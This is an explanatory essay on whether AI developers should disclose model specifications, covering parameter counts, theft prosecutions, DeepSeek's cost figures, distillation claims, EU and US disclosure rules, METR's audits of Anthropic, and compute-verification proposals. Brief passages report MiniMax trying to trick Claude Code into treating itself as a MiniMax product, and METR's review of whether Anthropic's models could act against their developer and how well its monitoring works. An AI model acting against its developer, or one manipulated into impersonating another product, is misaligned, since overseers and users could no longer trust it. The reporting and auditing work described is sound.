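Elon Musk talks about the size of his company's models more freely than any other head of a leading American developer. In April 2026 he said that Grok 4.20 had half a trillion parameters. He also gave figures for two of Anthropic's models, 1 trillion for Claude Sonnet and 5 trillion for Claude Opus.

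Musk is in a position to know the first number. For Anthropic's models, he must have relied on an outside estimate, a leak or a guess, and no public evidence shows which. Anthropic has not published the sizes of these models. Two months later, Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, still wrote only that Anthropic's two strongest models "are estimated to have trillions of parameters".

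The knowledge probes don't settle the matter either. Li estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has 1.3 trillion parameters, with an interval that ends a little above 4 trillion, but the estimate may be only a lower bound. Opus could therefore have 5 trillion parameters, or a third as many.

Even the published sizes of Musk's own models don't fit together:

| Model | Stated size | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
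| Grok 3 and Grok 4 | 3 trillion | Musk, by implication, in late 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | DeepLearning.AI, in 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.5 trillion | Musk, April 2026 |
| Base model for Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | Musk, May and June 2026 |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Musk, in late 2025 |

The first row comes from a remark Musk made to investors. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reported his claim that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, double the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from DeepLearning.AI, had earlier listed Grok 4 at 1.7 trillion. Stanford HAI compared Grok 4 with a 32-billion-parameter model "nearly 90 times" smaller, which implies a figure close to Musk's 3 trillion. A chief executive's offhand number can end up in a standard reference work, where readers can't see how weak its basis is.

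Musk said the base model for Grok 4.5 had 1.5 trillion parameters, about three times as many as the model then answering questions on X (NDTV Profit, 2026). He disclosed this while the new model was still in private testing, when the figure would have been most useful to a rival. He evidently valued the publicity more than the secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic may judge their own positions differently, but it is hard to see what they could have done with Musk's figure.

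### The files Linwei Ding took from Google

The fullest public record of a theft from an AI developer is from the prosecution of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan.

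The files described in detail how Google's TPU chips and GPU systems work. They also described the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a network card Google had designed for itself. Google meant some of the chip blueprints to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its need for Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

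Google had already published a good deal about its chips, including the speed and layout of the first TPU. Ding took the details that such papers leave out, which someone would need to build a similar system. The Justice Department did not list any model's parameter count among the secrets. Ding, who risked prison to take this material, apparently valued engineering detail far more than headline specifications.

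Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024, and in February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. A jury in San Francisco convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. In August Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place but set aside the espionage convictions, because the evidence did not show that Ding had known or intended during the period of the thefts that he would benefit the Chinese government.

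On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day short of a year in prison, though each theft count carried up to ten years. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

Chhabria seems to have found the thefts both determined and inept. In August, on the question of whether Ding was working for a government, he described them as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported. At the sentencing he called them a "systematic, brazen effort", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

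Rivals probably learned little. Ding told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, and a Zhisuan document from November 2023 said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". But the Justice Department did not describe any machine built from the files, and Ding's lawyers say Zhisuan is defunct. This fits RAND's point that stolen know-how helps only those with the means to use it. A start-up with Google's plans would still have needed thousands of advanced chips, or a factory able to make them.

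The case is better evidence that companies cannot rely on their own staff to keep secrets. Ding was a clumsy thief, yet he uploaded files for about a year while still working at Google, and prosecutors did not charge him until almost two years after the first upload.

### The recorder at OpenAI

The other prominent case has not yet come to trial. On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI then put a camera in the room. According to the FBI, the camera filmed Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and he has pleaded not guilty to a charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

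OpenAI said it had no sign that the arrested employee had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'* reports that people used the room to discuss technical research, product plans, business strategy and partnerships. If the allegation is true, the recorder would have captured whatever executives talked about there.

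In mid-November prosecutors said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. But in a filing on 23 November they described hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings, many of them about "what may be trade secrets". They had also found a photograph of a confidential document setting out terms for a partnership with another company, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026).

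The next day a prosecutor told the court that investigators had "certainly" found trade-secret material on the computer. Judge Alex Tse nevertheless ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond and said there was "no spy story" before the court, as The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reported. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia, and his lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to prove "illusory". The court has scheduled the trial for 20 January.

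Leaving GPT-6's parameter count out of a public document would not have protected against a microphone in a meeting room, or against the hackers who Google's Threat Intelligence Group said in September were increasingly targeting AI companies. These hackers go after model weights, source code and computing capacity, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

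Two prosecutions can't show how often developers lose their secrets, because courts see only the thieves who get caught. Having few cases could mean that thieves went undetected or that security worked, so the known thefts could be a small fraction of the total or most of it. The cases are more informative about what thieves want, though those who get caught may want different things from professionals who avoid detection.

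### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's experience shows that a published specification can be accurate and still mislead people. The company reported that training DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. About $5.33 million of that was for the main stage of training, $238,000 was for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and $10,000, or 5,000 chip-hours, was for the tuning that turned it into a usable assistant.

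Many readers took $5.6 million to be the price of building the model, despite DeepSeek's caveat about earlier research. Outside estimates range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. A gap that wide can't come from errors in the chip-hours, which outsiders have checked against the architecture. People were measuring different things:

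| Meaning of "what DeepSeek-V3 cost" | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Renting chips for the final run | $5.6 million |
| Building a data centre with 2,048 such chips | $66 million |
| All of the above, plus earlier research, failed runs, staff and other hardware | Unpublished |

The second row multiplies 2,048 chips by $32,000, the cost per H100-equivalent implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2. The result is probably too low, because computing power was more expensive when DeepSeek bought its chips. Still, it shows that an estimate can reach tens of millions of dollars without disputing any figure DeepSeek published.

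The comparison with American companies went wrong in the same way. TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* compares DeepSeek's numbers with Sam Altman's 2023 remark that training OpenAI's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. Altman didn't give details, and his figure may well have included more than a final run. The fairer comparison is with SemiAnalysis's estimate of about $63 million for the rental cost of GPT-4's final run. DeepSeek's run still cost about one-eleventh as much, but it also used about a seventh of the compute, if the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right.

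In September 2025 DeepSeek published a second low figure, a training cost of $294,000 for its reasoning model R1, in a paper in *Nature*. Press accounts attributed this to 80 hours of training on 512 H800 chips, but at $2 per chip-hour that comes to only about $82,000. Most of the rest was for R1-Zero, an earlier version from which the researchers had learned how to train R1. The $294,000 also excludes the DeepSeek-V3 base model, on which R1 was built. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* added about $6 million for the base model, for a total of about $6.3 million.

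The two models' costs are also hard to separate. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, but it had also tuned V3 on the outputs of an early model in the R1 series. The $10,000 for tuning V3 doesn't include the cost of making that early model. DeepSeek explained the limits of each figure, but the headlines left those explanations out.

DeepSeek's figures also did not show what other chips the company had, which mattered to the American government. US officials told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s, which American companies may not sell to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Three months later, in material published with the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledged for the first time that it also owned A100s, and said it had used them to prepare experiments with a smaller model, according to CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its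 hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*.

DeepSeek's figure of 2,048 H800s for V3 could be accurate even if the company owned many thousands of other chips. Outsiders could check the published run, but only someone with access to DeepSeek's data centres could check its unpublished inventory.

### Distillation by six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying from American models by distillation, which means training on another model's outputs. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies wrote that the companies had collected billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and called distillation the "critical core"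 of their development work.

According to the agencies, the companies got access through resellers called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from, and through premium subscriptions that whole teams shared. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The companies were especially interested in chains of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out before it answers. MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

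Some of the details are wrong or at least badly worded. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after DeepSeek had released V3 and R1. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but the dates they gave still don't fit. The error doesn't refute the wider accusation, but it is a reason to be cautious about the details.

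China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a "deliberate attack" on the country's AI industry. Shepard (2026) reported in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that the six companies did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions. At talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property.

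The developers' own papers are better evidence that the practice is widespread. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents, and NDTV published its findings in *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Distillation is legal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing models.

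Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges that three Chinese laboratories had with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Assuming an average of 1,000 tokens per exchange, since Anthropic's figure counts only exchanges, the total would be about 16 billion tokens, or a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. At Claude 3.5 Sonnet's price of $15 per million tokens, that would cost about $240,000.

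Distilled text is a tiny part of what a large model learns from, and a company still needs a strong base model and the chips to train it. But a small amount of text can have a large effect in the final tuning. Tuning took less than 0.2% of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University trained an Alibaba model further on only 10,750 examples, made from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1 model.

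The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. By the same numbers, the price of the answers would barely change the total. The larger cost is what an American company spent developing the skills that the answers show, and DeepSeek's accounts would never include that.

### What copying implies for the security argument

A company can distil a model using only its answers, which the developer sells, without knowing its size, architecture or training hardware. Keeping these details secret did nothing to prevent the copying that the agencies describe.

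Defenders of secrecy could argue that the campaigns show it works, because nobody would send millions of questions through a network of resellers if they could get the American training recipes more easily. This suggests that the recipes are worth guarding. It doesn't support hiding parameter counts, because a company that knew the count would need the model's answers just as much.

The agencies recommended that American developers look for suspicious accounts, share what they find with one another, and "subtly alter" their responses to anyone they suspect. None of these measures involves specifications, and altering responses would add another secret. A researcher wrongly suspected would get worse answers without being told, and would be even less able to repeat an experiment or notice a change in the model.

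The security argument also depends on how long a secret keeps its owner ahead. Reasoning models are a fairly clean example. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 without disclosing how it had trained the model, and it hid the full chain of thought from users. By the end of December, DeepSeek had a reasoning model good enough to help tune V3, and in January 2025 it released R1 and explained the method. Measured from the release of o1-preview to that of R1, OpenAI's lead was about four months.

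At Aschenbrenner's threefold yearly rate, four months of progress is equivalent to about 1.4 times as much compute, far less than the 10 to 100 times he had expected if nothing leaked.

Four months probably underestimates how long secrecy protected OpenAI's lead. The company had been working on the method before September 2024, and secrecy protected it completely during that time. Competitors began to catch up once customers could see that the method worked. OpenAI could have kept its lead longer by not selling the product, but no developer that depends on customers can do that for very long.

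It is also unclear how DeepSeek caught up. It may have found the method independently, learned from o1's answers, or heard about it from someone at OpenAI, and each would call for a different defence. And the example is a secret that did not last. If OpenAI has a method that no rival has matched, outsiders cannot include it in the comparison because they do not know it exists.

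## Showing specifications to regulators and auditors in confidence

Regulators and auditors who are allowed to see a developer's secrets but not publish them can learn things that outsiders can't, such as whether the developer has an unannounced method. Rivals gain nothing as long as the secrets don't leak. European law now relies on this arrangement, while in the United States it depends mostly on agreements between developers and private auditors. Some researchers want developers to be able to prove claims about training compute even to people they don't trust at all.

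### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, covers "general-purpose" AI models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Article 53 requires the developer of such a model to write technical documentation, keep it up to date, and give it on request to national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XI, include the architecture, the number of parameters, the computing resources and time used in training, and the known or estimated energy consumption.

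Developers must also give documentation to businesses that build products on their models, and according to the European Commission's *Annex XII*, it has to include the architecture and number of parameters. But the only technical information Article 53 requires developers to publish is a summary of the training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties because anyone can inspect those models, but the exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk".

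Compute largely determines which models fall into that category. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

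Outsiders can use published and leaked figures to tell whether some models are above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above it, and so is GPT-4 if the leaked figures are right. DeepSeek-V3, at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, used about a third of the threshold amount. The chip-hours Meta published for its Llama 4 models imply a combined total of 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so outsiders can't tell from them whether any one of those models crossed the threshold.

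The Act's preamble counts the compute used to generate synthetic training text and to tune the model afterwards, as well as the final training run, so a developer's published pretraining figure may be lower than the total the Act counts. The threshold also becomes less meaningful as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given result keeps halving every eight months, a developer can match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations two years later using about an eighth of the compute, and the presumption will not apply to the newer model.

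### How the documentation form divides the facts

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The *Transparency Chapter of the Code of Practice* comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that assigns each fact to the people who need it:

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Businesses building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description | General description | General description |
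| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Training time | Days, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range of months | Nothing |
| Size of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |
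| Compute for a sample task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

The recommended length for the general description of a model's architecture is 20 words, so "a transformer with a mixture of experts" would probably be enough. The highest range for the parameter count is "more than 1 trillion". If outside estimates are right, a business building on GPT-5.5 would learn from its range only what outsiders already believe. Annex XII calls for the number itself, but Article 53 makes the duty to customers subject to trade secret protection, and the form's drafters settled on a range.

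The AI Office could learn more than the form lists. The form has no entry for active parameters, but the counting formula gives them once compute and training tokens are known. Its sample entries of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens would imply

2.4 × 10²⁵ / (6 × 1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 270 billion active parameters

National authorities could work out the active count too, even though they get only a range for the total. They receive the compute used for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. Producing a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations for that task. An official could divide that figure by 200,000 to get the 100 billion, though long prompts would make the result less exact. The form therefore lets national officials calculate the active count, which is more useful than the exact total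 it withholds.

The chip-days let the Office check the FLOP figure a developer reports. The form's examples are 400,000 days on A100 chips and 200,000 on H100s. Running at peak speed in the common 16-bit number format, those chips would perform about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer that reported them alongside 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP would be claiming 86% utilisation, when 30–50% is usual, and the Office would have reason to ask how. The examples only illustrate how to fill in each box. The public can't make this check for any leading American model.

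Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces the confidentiality rule, which requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. The rule has an exception, based on EU trade-secret law, for people who reveal a secret to expose wrongdoing in the public interest. Officials may ask only for the items on the form that they strictly need for their current work, and must state their legal basis and purpose.

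Trade-secret claims will probably make enforcement harder, according to a 2025 analysis on the Oxford Law Blogs. The problem seems most likely to arise with the documentation for customers, since Article 53 lets developers weigh disclosure against protecting their trade secrets. It is less of a problem with the AI Office, because the confidentiality rule governs how officials handle a parameter count but doesn't entitle a developer to withhold it.

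### European enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A few weeks before enforcement began, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but leaving Article 53 as it was.

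The Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests asked developers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and outside testing, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office.

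The Commission has not identified the companies it questioned. A spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Nothing public shows whether the AI Office has asked any developer for a parameter count. Since developers give the Office their Article 53 documentation only on request, officials may not yet have used their right to know the sizes of the leading models.

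The new procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) extend the Commission's access beyond documents. From July, it can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, up to everything the developer's own employees can see. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the inspectors test.

The regulation also protects secrets when a developer faces a fine. The developer has a right to see the evidence against it, which might include a competitor's documents. The regulation normally gives the full file only to named outside lawyers and experts, who may not pass it on to the company that hired them. If any of them later takes a job with that company or one of its competitors, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents.

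A regulator can have the power to inspect specifications but too few staff to do it. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to cover every provider of general-purpose models on the European market, and the largest developers employ thousands of people each. The Commission can hire outside experts, but it has to find people who know the field and have few ties to the companies.

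### American thresholds and redactions

The United States briefly had a system of confidential reporting. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had to report them too. That is roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s in 16-bit format, and at full speed such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in less than 12 days.

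The Commerce Department proposed detailed rules for quarterly reports in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025. The order had required companies to report hardware details that they could give without describing any model. SpaceX's Colossus 2 would be more than ten times over the order's threshold for a cluster, though SpaceX has since told investors as much as the order would have required it to tell the government.

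States have passed their own laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and includes the compute used for later tuning. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the state keeps those summaries out of public records.

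SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away. It must also keep the full version for five years, which preserves the evidence for a later investigation. But the law doesn't require anyone to publish a model's size or compute, or to report them to the state.

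A developer therefore decides for itself whether it has crossed California's threshold. This matters mainly for companies close to it, because the state's lawyers would have to start from the same kind of estimate as any other outsider. Nobody seriously doubts that the strongest models are above the threshold. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours for Grok 4 comes to about 3 or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

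New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that legislators passed in 2025 let state officials see a developer's safety plan with almost nothing redacted, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

| Law | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Who gets the details | Status in December 2026 |
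|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The AI Office, on request | Enforced since August 2026 |
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | The Commerce Department | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The public, with redactions, and a state agency | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | The public, with redactions, and a state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Congress has passed nothing comparable. According to the newsletter Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members had put forward three major proposals by early December, each of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, giving American officials something close to the access the Commission now has.

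Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, another of the congressional proposals, and thinks it would override so much state law that passing it might be no better than passing nothing. Depending on the final wording, it could override rules like California's on redaction.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

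The United States has no federal inspector, and the closest equivalent is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models and assesses their risks. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its models with some passages removed, and METR has read the unredacted versions. Comparing METR's conclusions with the public versions gives some idea of how much a redaction can hide.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of the report made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence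 suggested.

The next month METR looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making the work significantly faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

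The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement and mattered only because of the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A developer near a threshold has a reason to describe its position favourably, and only someone who has seen the underlying estimate can tell how close it is. The same problem could arise with a compute threshold in law.

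METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

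Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that revealing what drove the speed-up would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His defence combines the commercial and racing arguments for secrecy. It is stronger here than it would be for a parameter count, because a method that speeds up research would help any rival with enough chips. Anthropic had also let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, from which rivals would learn far more than from the size of a model already on sale.

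Readers now have to trust METR for much of the argument. That is better than having to trust Anthropic, since METR published a conclusion less favorable to the company than Anthropic's own. But if METR misjudged the evidence, few people could tell. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret it, so a second auditor with the same access might have reached a different conclusion.

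### How independent the auditors are

The terms of access have varied a good deal, even within one autumn:

| Arrangement | What the auditors could see | What the company could do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | The private report, internal data and interviews with staff | Redact anything not already public |
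| Six METR staff embedded at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, with no veto |
| Four organisations embedded at OpenAI | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Anthropic announced the embedded staff in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The most important change is that companies lose their veto over publication. With a veto, a company can publish the favourable reviews and withhold the others, and readers can't tell whether it has done so.

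Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thinks the comparison with banks counts against Anthropic. He told Global Security Mag (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*) that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, while six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. Bank examiners also have a legal right to stay, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

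An auditor that depends on invitations has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that invite it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, discusses how working relationships with the companies affected the redactions and what METR published. Declaring the problem helps readers allow for it but doesn't remove it. The October review is some evidence that METR is willing to be critical. In it, METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate" for ruling out misalignment, when Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

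The EU has a stricter rule. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any contract the expert has had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The rule doesn't ban experts with such contracts. But the organisations that know the leading laboratories best are the ones that have worked inside them, so the Commission may have to choose between experts who know the laboratories well and experts who are more independent of them.

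An auditor who already has access to a company under one of these arrangements could confirm a single figure with little extra work, although none of them is mainly meant for checking technical specifications. The auditor could check the company's training compute figure against its records and publish one sentence stating whether the model is above or below a legal threshold. A rival would learn almost nothing from that sentence, and the developer would have little excuse for redacting it.

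### Proving a compute claim without showing the model

An auditor's certificate still requires everyone to trust the auditor. Two governments checking each other's AI developers might not agree on an auditor, so researchers have looked for evidence that would convince a suspicious inspector without revealing how a model works.

The simplest evidence is a log of chip-hours, which contains nothing about the model's design. Multiplying the hours by the chip's peak speed gives the most computation the chips could have done. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800-hours for all of V3's training, which is at most 2 × 10²⁵ operations at the chip's peak speed in 8-bit numbers. If an inspector could confirm the log, it would prove that V3 was below the American threshold of 10²⁶. The true figure is also below the European threshold, at about a third of it, but the log could not prove this because it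 doesn't show how efficiently the chips ran. It also wouldn't reveal a second, undeclared training run.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a fuller scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after the model DeepMind used to show that developers had been making models too large. It relies on a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing any number in the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the file. In outline, the scheme works like this:

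1. While a chip is training a model, its built-in software occasionally takes a hash of the weights in its memory and stores it where the chip's owner can't alter it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the settings and regular copies of the weights. It gives the inspectors a hash of this record, so it can't rewrite the record later.
3. The inspectors choose chips at random and read their stored hashes.
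4. The developer loads its record onto a computer that both sides trust and that can't send data out. Software there checks that every hash from the sampled chips matches a declared run.
5. The software picks random segments of the run, repeats the training from one saved copy of the weights, and checks that it arrives at the next. It also adds up the operations.
6. The inspectors receive only the result, such as "all sampled chips accounted for, total below 10²⁶".

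The third step needs relatively few inspections. Suppose a company owns a million H100s and uses 10,000 of them for an undeclared run, which at 40% utilisation would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. If each of those 10,000 chips stored at least one hash during the run, a random sample of 300 of the company's chips would have only a 5% chance of missing all of them (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The number of inspections needed depends on the share of chips involved, so a company ten times larger that hid the same share would need no more.

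Repeating the training is the main computing cost of checking a training record. If DeepSeek had divided V3's main run into 1,000 segments, repeating ten of them would have cost about 1% of the $5.33 million it spent, or $53,000. If a quarter of the segments in the record were false, repeating ten at random would have about a 94% chance of exposing at least one. If only ten were false, the check would miss them all about 90% of the time, and an auditor would have to repeat about 260 segments for a 95% chance of finding one.

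Storage is cheap by comparison. One copy of V3's weights takes 1.3 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand copies take 1.3 petabytes. The inspectors would also need the running averages that the training algorithm keeps, which can take several times as much space. At about $20 a terabyte, the disks would cost roughly $100,000. On these assumptions, the checks would add about 3% to the cost of the run, not counting the inspectors, the trusted computer or changes to the chips.

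The harder problems are technical. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the results differ slightly, so an inspector who repeats a segment of training has to accept a near match. Cheats can exploit that tolerance. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) showed ways to produce a false training record that passes this kind of check with less computation than real training. An owner might also tamper with a chip's software. Inspectors can sample only the chips they know about, so Shavit's scheme requires governments to track chips from the factory, which they have not done for the millions already sold.

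A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets one party convince another that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing the numbers in it or relying on a trusted computer. These proofs are slow to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2024) reported that proving one training step for an image model with 10 million parameters took about 15 minutes, although checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds. A modern AI chip could do the arithmetic for that step in well under a millisecond. GPT-3 has 17,500 times as many parameters and needed far more steps, so proving a whole frontier training run is not feasible with these methods.

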